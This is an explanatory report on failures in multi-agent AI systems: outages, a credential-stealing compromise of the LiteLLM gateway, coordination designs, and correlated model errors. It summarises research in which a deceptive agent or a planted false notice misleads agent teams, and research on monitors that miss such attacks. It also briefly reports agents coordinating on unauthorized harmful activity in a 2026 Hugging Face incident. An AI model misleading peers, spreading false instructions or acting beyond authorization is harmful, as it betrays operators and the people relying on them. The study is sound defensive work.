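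The incident on 19 July followed the pattern of an overload cascade. OpenAI lost one copy of a database that supported an internal identity service, and the remaining copies could not handle all the work. Slow database requests made caches of recent results less effective, which put more load on other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic away, so engineers began redirecting it by hand 38 minutes after the trouble started, and service was back to normal 19 minutes later. The company said it would test whether its services could survive the loss of a database copy. The 14 July overload had a simpler cause. OpenAI had directed too much web traffic to a small part of its capacity.

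People who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT during the 21 July outage, and OpenAI reported no direct effect on how its models processed requests. An agent with a working session could probably have continued, while one that needed to log in again would have had to wait. Intoxalock's outage similarly stranded only the drivers who were due for a calibration.

In three of the incidents, automation meant to protect or maintain the service contributed to the damage:

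- Before the outage on 4 March, a safety mechanism had paused some changes to how computers were assigned to models. Other software kept adding changes to the queue, using outdated information. When the pause ended, OpenAI's systems made all the changes together and took many computers out of service.
- On 23 July, after the network had first recovered, a supplier's automatic defence against floods of malicious traffic began dropping OpenAI's traffic, causing a second wave of errors.
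- On 25 July, engineers reversed a faulty configuration update, but a bug kept them from blocking it properly. OpenAI's deployment software then installed it again.

OpenAI did not explain what triggered the supplier's defence on 23 July. One plausible reason is that traffic returning or moving between regions can look like an attack. The March incident also suggests that anyone who pauses a fleet of agents during an outage should check that each waiting task is still needed, then release the tasks gradually.

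Anthropic's public explanations are shorter. It attributed errors in two Claude models on 26 and 27 March 2026 to a slow internal network and fixed them by moving the work to other equipment, according to a copy of its statement published by Pingoru (2026). On 23 November 2026, errors affected Claude models from the small Haiku 5.5 to the large Fable 5.2. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) put the disruption at 78 minutes, although Anthropic had deployed a fix after 18 minutes. Switching from one Claude model to another would have given an agent little protection that day, because the fault affected both.

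A backup from another company is safer, but it can fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had outages. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, traced its outage to Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". ChatGPT's trouble began 73 minutes after Grok's, which could suggest that people switching services overloaded it, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* concluded that the companies' explanations did not settle whether the outages had a common cause.

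Most evidence about how outages affect agents shows only which products stopped working. In September 2025, an outage of about half an hour disabled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with the company's other main services. *Developers joke about “coding like cavemen” as AI service suffers major outage* (Edwards, 2025) described how developers reacted. A year later, during the overlapping outages, *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), a notice from Duke University's computing department, warned that other applications that relied on OpenAI's models were also affected. Neither account records how many agents stopped halfway through a task, switched provider or repeated an action. The companies that run the agents would have that information but have little reason to publish it.

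### A compromised model gateway

A shared component can also harm its users while every service is running. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that lets an application reach many model providers in the same way. Developers may install it to make switching providers easier and so reduce their dependence on one company, but they then depend on LiteLLM.

On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index for Python software. They contained code that collected passwords, access keys and other credentials from the computers that ran it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people could have received these versions without choosing to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers may install it automatically.

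Published figures for the exposure disagree:

| Source | Time the versions were available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, from a company that reported the malicious release, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) both drew on PyPI's data. Much of the gap between their download counts comes from the different lengths of time they cover, though neither report explains the gap. Downloads are also a poor count of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day and a single infected computer may hold credentials for a whole company.

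FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. The rest either required a particular safe version or excluded versions that recent. The proportion of installations at risk was lower. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. Many developers had fixed the version in their own projects, even where the packages they used would have accepted a newer one. LiteLLM's official ready-made installation also used fixed versions, and the company said people using it were unaffected.

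PyPI stopped the downloads by quarantining the two versions. LiteLLM removed them, replaced its maintainers' credentials and paused new releases, then published a clean version by 30 March. These steps protected future users but could not cancel credentials that the code had already collected. They were for cloud accounts, databases and other services, so LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the computer as compromised and replace it. A provider's repair eventually ends an outage for everyone, but after this attack each affected organisation had to replace its own credentials, and no one has published how many did.

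PyPI recommended that software publishers use credentials that expire quickly, and that developers wait a few days before installing new releases. By every published estimate, a three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advised developers to use a tool that exempts those fixes from the wait. Waiting helps only if someone discovers the problem before the wait ends. FutureSearch attributed the quick discovery of the LiteLLM release to a bug in the malicious code, and a version without that bug might have gone unnoticed for longer than three days.

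## Does central or distributed coordination give attackers more openings?

The attack on LiteLLM worked through one program that many agents shared. A distributed design removes that kind of central target but usually gives an attacker more openings, because the attacker can enter through any agent whose messages others accept. The harm from each opening depends on how far a false message spreads and whether anyone can notice it.

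### Four designs compared

A team of agents can have a central coordinator or consist of peers that message each other directly. In a hierarchical design, the coordinator instructs team leaders, who instruct workers. Agents with a shared memory read and write a common store, such as a database or running notes, and may never message each other.

| Design | Main entry points | Reach of one compromised point | Who can notice a fault |
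|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The coordinator | Every agent from the coordinator, often only one from a worker | The coordinator, unless it is the part at fault |
| Hierarchical | The coordinator and each team leader | Everyone from the top, one team from a leader | The level above, which may see only summaries |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent and the links between them | Its neighbours at first, then everyone if they repeat the message | Any peer that receives conflicting reports |
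| Shared memory | The store and every agent that can write to it | Every agent that reads the false entry | Any reader, if the store records who wrote what |

The operator of a centralised system can concentrate its defences on the coordinator, but an intruder who gets past them can affect everyone. For example, someone with access to Yandex Taxi's dispatch could send orders to any driver.

Suppose an intruder has an independent 1% chance each year of compromising each component. In a central system with 100 workers, the coordinator has a 1% chance of being compromised and misleading all 100. In a group of 100 peers, the chance that at least one is compromised is 63%. If each compromised peer affects only itself, an average of one peer is affected each year, which equals the average number of workers misled through the coordinator. If each compromised peer also misleads three others, the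 average rises to about four.

The operator of the central system could make the coordinator ten times harder to compromise, which is easier than doing the same for 100 peers. The average would then fall to 0.1 compromised agents a year, but the worst case would still be all 100. The calculation also assumes that the peers are compromised independently, which is unlikely if they all run the same software.

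Attackers have many openings under either design. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts the attack surface into seven layers, only one of which is coordination between agents. Others include the underlying model, an agent's memory and its tools. Removing the coordinator does little to protect a peer-to-peer team whose members all use the same compromised tool.

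Even someone monitoring the agents can miss an attack. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence may be split among messages, shared memory and tool outputs, with each piece looking harmless on its own. Their detector therefore tracks how agents influence one another across the whole system. This is a reason to have some central monitoring of a team, even if the agents make their own decisions. But a monitor that reads everything is also an attractive target, and one that can stop agents could stop them by mistake.

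### How many faulty peers a group can tolerate

In a peer-to-peer design, each agent has to decide which of the others to believe. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved how large a group must be to do this reliably. They allowed up to $f$ members to be arbitrarily faulty, meaning that they might stay silent, make mistakes or tell different members different things. If members cannot sign their messages, guaranteeing agreement requires a group of size

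$$n \ge 3f+1.$$

One faulty member therefore requires a group of at least four, and two require at least seven.

A convoy of three driverless trucks, A, B and C, shows why three are too few. Truck A sends the others an instruction to go or to wait. The trucks that work correctly must all make the same choice, and if A is one of them, the others must follow its instruction.

Suppose B hears "go" from A, but C reports that A said "wait". Either C is lying or A gave two different instructions, and B receives the same messages in both cases. If C is lying, A is not faulty, so B must follow A's instruction and go. Since B cannot tell the cases apart, it must also go when A is faulty. But in that case C is not faulty, and it heard "wait" from A and a report from B that A said "go". By the same reasoning, C must follow A's instruction and wait, so the two non-faulty trucks do different things.

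A fourth truck, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, and each follows the majority:

- If A is faulty and tells B and C to go but D to wait, all three end up with two reports of "go" and one of "wait". They all go.
- If D is faulty and A tells everyone to go, B and C each have two reports of "go", whatever D tells them. They both go.

The argument that three trucks are too few also applies to larger groups. Six members, two of them faulty, can do no better than three trucks, one of them faulty, because each pair of members can be treated as one truck.

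Unforgeable signatures let three trucks cope with one faulty member, because B and C can show each other A's contradictory instructions. But signatures would not have stopped the false reports in the simulated traffic-signal attack, which came from a vehicle with valid credentials.

Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols work by outnumbering faulty members, so they guarantee agreement only while the number of faulty members stays within a limit. A group of ten can tolerate three. An attacker can exceed that limit at once by exploiting a flaw that all ten share, as similar language models may, or by freely adding fake members.

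The theorem also assumes that sound members keep following the rules however many false messages they receive. A language-model agent may instead accept a false claim and pass it on, so the number of faulty members can grow during the discussion.

### Experiments with a misleading agent

*MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen et al., 2025) tested how much harm one bad agent could do to medical teams of five agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers replaced one agent in each team with one instructed to mislead its colleagues, then gave the teams 5,000 disguised harmful requests. Another language model scored the safety of the results out of 90, using the American Medical Association's ethical principles. It scored both the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the full text.

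| Design | Fall in safety score, first 100 tokens | Fall in safety score, full text |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool of messages | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Central leader | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Layers | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Peer-to-peer | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The 3.6% figure for the central team is probably too low, since the scores Chen and colleagues list for it fall by about 5.0% on average.

These results come from one round of discussion. By the third round, the central team's losses had grown to 17.2% and 18.7%, while the peer-to-peer team's stayed at 2% to 3%. Larger teams generally resisted attacks better. When the shared-pool team grew from three agents to six, its loss on the first 100 tokens fell from 13.2% to 8.8%.

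The scoring may have exaggerated the peer-to-peer team's advantage. The scorer judged the central team by its leader's verdict but the peer-to-peer team by its whole exchange, in which four sound contributions could dilute one bad one. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because the scorer also judged the shared-pool team by its whole discussion, and that team did worst. Letting every agent write to a common pool still appears riskier than letting agents weigh messages from separate peers.

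Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how a single false statement spreads in *From Spark to Fire*. They built teams of three or four agents with six popular software frameworks. Two frameworks arranged the agents in a chain, two in a star around a coordinator and two in a mesh where every agent could read the whole conversation. They planted a plausible but outdated notice in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents relied on it.

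The notice eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth. Some of these teams included an agent to review the work, but that reviewer may see only material already based on the mistake.

In the two star frameworks, a false notice that started with the coordinator spread to all the agents. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A coordinator can therefore limit the spread of faults that start elsewhere, but it can also pass its own faults to every agent.

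The same layout did not always give the same protection. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim, disguised to look credible, in an ordinary message. Across three kinds of task, the claim appeared in LangGraph's final output in at least 98% of runs, compared with 32% to 52% for CrewAI. Both use a star layout, so other details, such as how the coordinator chooses what to pass on, must matter too.

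### Why a mesh can spread errors as fast as a star

Xie and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to a simpler experiment, in which five agents passed around a meaningless codeword for five rounds. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent picks up the codeword from one neighbour in a round, and $\delta$ the chance that it later drops it. The model predicts that a small infection will grow if

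$$\beta g > \delta,$$

where $g$ measures how strongly the layout lets influence circulate. (Mathematically, it is the spectral radius of the matrix that records which agents read which.) For five agents, $g$ is 2 in a star and 4 in a full mesh.

| Layout | $\beta$ | $g$ | $\beta g$ | Agents reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
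| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

In this experiment, each link in the mesh was about half as likely to pass on the codeword, but the mesh had more links, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The chain's $g$ is zero because nothing travels back to an earlier agent, so the formula predicts no growth. Yet a codeword that starts at the front can still pass down the line to almost every agent. Xie and colleagues describe their measure as a heuristic, and a designer who relied on it alone would greatly overestimate a chain's safety. Because the codeword had no meaning, the agents had no reason to doubt it, so the experiment measures exposure better than it measures how easily false claims persuade agents.

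### Experiments with ordinary mistakes

Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. Kim and colleagues, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared designs in which these were the only errors. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of their 260 configurations, 180 covered web research, financial analysis, office work and planning in the game Minecraft, and 80 covered software repair and command-line work.

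| Design | Tasks completed | Estimated error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Isolated agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Central with some peer messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The central design had clearly lower estimated amplification than the peer-to-peer one, but the two were almost equal in tasks completed. Amplification measures the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency, amplification by itself had no significant relationship with success.

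The kind of task affected completion rates more than the choice between central and peer-to-peer coordination. In financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, the central team completed 63.1% of tasks and the peer-to-peer team 60.9%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, a single agent completed 56.8%, compared with 28.2% for the central team and 33.2% for the peer-to-peer team.

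Teams that added peer messages to a central design also had more misunderstandings and conflicts between agents. These affected 12.4% of the mixed teams' work, compared with 1.8% for central teams and 3.2% for peer-to-peer teams. A mixed design gives agents more ways to check the team's work, but it also has more rules that they can get wrong.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found no benefit from an orchestrator. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Five team designs used the same model, tools and basic instructions, with web search turned off. They graded forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04.

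A pipeline of three agents working in sequence had the best forecasting score, 0.153 (lower is better). Three independent agents scored 0.159 when a program averaged their forecasts, an orchestrator with specialists scored 0.162, and a group that had to keep talking until it agreed did worst, at 0.181. None of the differences between designs was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the questions that every design completed, the gap between the orchestrator and the independent agents was so small that confirming it would take more than a million questions. The orchestrator cost $0.31 a question, compared with $0.10 for the independent agents.

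### When a central checker helps

A simple model explains much of the disagreement. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a job with $n$ subtasks, each of which goes wrong with probability $p$. A hub detects each error with probability $d$, and the job fails if even one error gets through. If errors are independent, the chance of failure is

$$1-[1-p(1-d)]^n.$$

This leaves out the hub's own mistakes. If the hub ruins a fraction $h$ of jobs that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance of failure becomes

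$$1-(1-h)[1-p(1-d)]^n.$$

Suppose a job has five subtasks, each with a 10% chance of error:

| Arrangement | Chance that the job fails |
|---|---|
| No checker | 41% |
| Checker catches three-quarters of errors and makes none | 12% |
| The same checker also ruins 10% of jobs | 21% |
| The same checker also ruins 33% of jobs | 41% |
| An attacker controls the checker and ruins every job | 100% |

In this example, a checker is worth having unless it ruins about a third of the jobs itself. The central teams that Kim and colleagues studied had a sound orchestrator, so they resemble the second row. Xie and colleagues planted an error in the coordinator, which is close to the last row. The growing losses in the medical experiment suggest that a leader can also come to ruin more jobs as it keeps taking input from a bad agent.

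The forecasting experiment does not fit the model, because one poor forecast does not ruin an average. If two agents estimate 60% and a third estimates 90%, the average is 70%. Averaging had already reduced individual errors, which left less for an orchestrator to correct. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a program joined the isolated agents' answers without comparing them, so "independent agents" describes a much weaker design there than in the forecasting experiment.

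The model also implies that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. Under its assumptions, splitting a job among $n$ agents makes failure at most $n$ times as likely, and Kim and colleagues used teams of at most four agents in their main experiments.

A designer can reduce the danger from a faulty checker by limiting what it can do. The safety units in Michigan could stop unsafe signals but not set timings. Similarly, a checker for software agents could be able to block messages without being able to write its own. An attacker who controlled it could stop the work but not use it to spread false instructions.

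Xie and colleagues tested a checker that compares each claim with those it has already confirmed, blocks contradictions and sends them back for correction. In its fastest setting, it produced a usable result free of the planted error in 88% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. This setting used about 1.7 times as many tokens for each safe result. The strictest setting raised the success rate to 93% but used about 4.5 times as many. Blocking was essential. In a related test, a version that looked for errors but did not block them avoided infection in only 3.1% of runs, barely better than no defence.

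### Trust-weighted coordination of vehicles

Connected vehicles can combine central and distributed coordination by giving more weight to vehicles that have proved reliable. In one such design, each car steers and brakes for itself, while a roadside unit keeps a trust score for every car nearby. The score rises when a car's reports match what other cars and roadside sensors observe, and falls when they don't. If car $i$ reports a value $x_i$ and has trust score $w_i$, the combined estimate is

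$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose three honest cars report a 40-metre gap in traffic and a fourth falsely reports 100 metres. A plain average gives 55 metres, which could lead a car to pull out too soon. If the honest cars have scores of 0.9 and the fourth has 0.1, weighting each report by its car's score gives about 42 metres.

This protection assumes that trusted cars stay honest and that every reporting car exists. A car that behaves well until its score also reaches 0.9 can then pull the estimate back to 55 metres with a single lie. If the system gives each newcomer a score of 0.3, an attacker who invents ten cars that report 100 metres can raise the estimate to about 72 metres. The roadside unit therefore needs to confirm that each identity belongs to a real car and to check the cars' reports against independent sensors.

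The unit itself must also be secure. A compromised unit could give low scores to cars that report accurately, though it would normally affect only the vehicles at one location. A cautious design would let each car's own sensors override the combined estimate. A report from a trusted car could then make another car slow down, but could never make it enter a gap that its own sensors showed was too small.

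## When do separate agents fail together?

A vote among agents corrects a mistake only if most of them do not make it. Even a group large enough to satisfy the $3f+1$ rule can fail if its members share a flaw. Agents without a central coordinator can still fail together because of other things they have in common.

### What agents can have in common

| Source of correlation | How agents fail together | Does changing one agent's model help? |
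|---|---|---|
| Same model | An input that misleads one misleads the others | Usually |
| Same training data | Different models learn the same mistake | Only partly |
| Same software update | A faulty map or setting reaches every agent | Only if the new agent gets its updates elsewhere |
| Same supplier | All stop when a cloud region fails, as in the Amazon outage | Only if the new model runs elsewhere |
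| Same outside signal | All react to a dark traffic light or a false vehicle count | Rarely |
| Same decision rule | All stop, or all retry, under the same conditions | No, because the rule is usually in other software |

Buying agents from several companies addresses some of these sources of shared failure. But according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a difference in vendor is weak evidence that agents will fail independently, because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

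Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point to the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had authorized. Few refused. One likely reason is that their models were similar, but the agents were also in contact with one another, so some may have gone along with the rest.

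### The common-cause model

The nuclear industry has studied this problem since the 1970s because a shared cause can defeat redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Three backup pumps help little if one flood stops them all. Engineers therefore look for groups of components that are likely to fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists a common manufacturer, maintenance and environment among the similarities that define such a group.

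The beta-factor model, the simplest common-cause model, splits each component's failures into a fraction $\beta$ that comes from a shared cause and a remainder that is independent. It assumes that the shared cause disables every component in the group at once, as the software company PTC states in its guide *Beta Factor Model*.

The same model can describe three agents that decide by majority. Suppose each errs with probability $p$. The shared cause then misleads all three with probability $\beta p$. The rest of the time, each errs independently with probability $q$, which has to be

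$$q=\frac{(1-\beta)p}{1-\beta p}$$

for its total error rate to stay at $p$. The chance of a wrong majority is

$$\beta p+(1-\beta p)(3q^2-2q^3),$$

where $3q^2-2q^3$ is the chance that at least two of three independent agents are wrong.

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's errors instead come from a shared cause, that cause misleads all three 5% of the time. In the remaining 95% of cases, each agent is wrong about 5.3% of the time, which makes the majority wrong in another 0.8% of all cases. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time in total.

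| Share of errors with a common cause | Wrong majority of three | All three wrong | Wrong majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When half the errors are shared, voting still reduces the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. But adding agents cannot reduce it below 5%, and unanimity is much weaker evidence because all three agents are wrong together 50 times as often as they would be if they were independent.

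Real shared causes usually make only some components fail, so more detailed models estimate separately how often two, three or more fail together. Those estimates need records of past joint failures, which are scarce for new systems. The example also assumes that agents misled by the same cause all give the same wrong answer. If their answers differed, there might be no majority, and someone would at least notice the problem.

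### Programs written separately

Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases.

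Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The reported test statistic implies that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student remembered only one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. The common faults appeared at both universities, so teaching at one university cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

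Knight and Leveson tested a single small problem and concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its advocates disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Proving that programs fail independently would be harder than disproving it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two programs should fail together less than once in a billion runs, checking that would take billions of runs.

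*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, at least two of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

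The researchers also tried majority voting in every possible group of three programs, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, individual programs would have averaged about 173 failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that many programs shared.

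### Wrong answers that language models share

Agents that answer questions or review documents may also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took pairs of models from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests and, when both models were wrong, checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and counted how often all nine were wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) made the same count for 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems.

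| Study | Sample | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, first leaderboard | 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% chose the same wrong answer | 33% by random choice |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, second leaderboard | 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% chose the same wrong answer | 12.7% by random choice |
| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 items | All wrong on 51 items | Fewer than 1 if independent |
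| Chen | 67 models, 330 problems | All wrong on 17 problems (5.2%) | About 2%, predicted from pairwise correlations |

The random-choice baselines are easy to exceed because a well-designed multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong option, which would attract people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key also count as shared errors. Kohli's key was the majority view of 100 people, many of whom disagreed on the harder items. He found that differences in item difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or about 14% when he sorted the items by difficulty more finely.

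Kohli also converted the correlation into a number of effectively independent votes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The nine judges had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.391$, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best single member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy.

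Correlations between pairs of agents can still miss a cause that affects all of them. Suppose three agents answer four questions. A different agent is wrong on each of the first three questions, and all three are wrong on the fourth. Each agent is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together on one question in four, as if they were independent. But all three fail together on one question in four, twice the rate that independence predicts. Chen argues that operators should directly measure how often all the models fail on the same question, because no vote or choice among their answers can be right on those questions. His estimate of this rate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

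### Choosing models that differ

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. But a more accurate model has fewer errors to share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

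$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each err 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err together 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of AI models from the same family with pairs from different families, testing 15 openly available models on five sets of true and false claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier the order reversed, at 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular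 pair reveals far more about its shared errors than checking who made the models.

An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the operator can ask two models separately whether an invoice is overdue and whether it is not overdue. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But the check misses cases where both models confidently choose the wrong answer, because their answers look the same as correct agreement.

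Tieman and Markou tried to choose models that were likely to make different mistakes. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink each pair of models' answers together. Answers that compress well together tend to share patterns in their text. They then used the results to pick groups of five models for ten unrelated tests. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. This is a worthwhile gain for little effort, but the models' mistakes were still far from independent. The tests did not involve agents that use tools, which the researchers left to future work.

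A poorly chosen panel of models can do worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

### The argument over algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

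In one model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the pool is large and has one outstanding candidate. A shared algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time, and each firm's own recruiters do so 60% of the time. Otherwise, she ranks far down the list.

| A firm's chance of hiring her | The other firm uses recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
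|---|---|---|
| This firm uses recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each of the two firms does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 42% if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm misses her, both firms miss her, whereas with independent recruiters, one may still pick her after the other misses her.

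*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies how shared errors harm the people being judged. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every employer's software makes the same mistake. The paper measures the overlap in errors by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if their decisions were independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, independent errors would leave 1% wrongly refused by both. If the observed figure is 5%, the ratio is five.

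They expected the ratio to rise as systems shared more components. Sharing training data generally did raise it, but sharing a base model gave mixed results. In their image tests, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a common base, possibly because the base model had learned from a much larger and more varied set of images. Sharing a component therefore doesn't always make failures more alike, particularly if the shared component is better than what it replaces.

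Defenders of shared systems can also cite their accuracy. In simulated job markets, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models made more similar decisions than randomly chosen ones. Firms using language models did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen one. Applicants who received offers, however, got jobs they ranked higher, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

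The same study gives some support to the worry about exclusion. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is consistent with the 2021 proof, which shows that a loss is possible but not that it must be large. In the invented example, the chance that either firm hires the best candidate falls only from 84% to 80%.

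A shared system also spreads its costs across many users, so its operator can afford better security than most of them could buy alone. One repair can reach everyone within hours, whereas the owners of 20 separate systems would each have to find and fix the fault. But a faulty update can break every agent just as quickly. An operator can reduce this risk by sending updates to a small share of agents first, though this delays urgent repairs for the others.

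### When diversity is worth its cost

In the voting example, when half the errors are shared, the vote of three ordinary agents is wrong 5.8% of the time. A single agent with a lower error rate is cheaper and more accurate than the three. If the three agents were independent, the single agent would need an error rate below 2.8% to beat them, so correlation strengthens the case for spending the money on one good system.

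Writing separate versions used to be too expensive for most software, since $N$ programs cost about $N$ times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have greatly reduced that cost. Suppose each agent costs 10 cents per decision. Adding two more agents costs another 20 cents per decision and, if half the errors are shared, prevents about 4.2 wrong decisions in every hundred. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs more than about $5, which is clearly true of approving a large payment but probably not of sorting emails.

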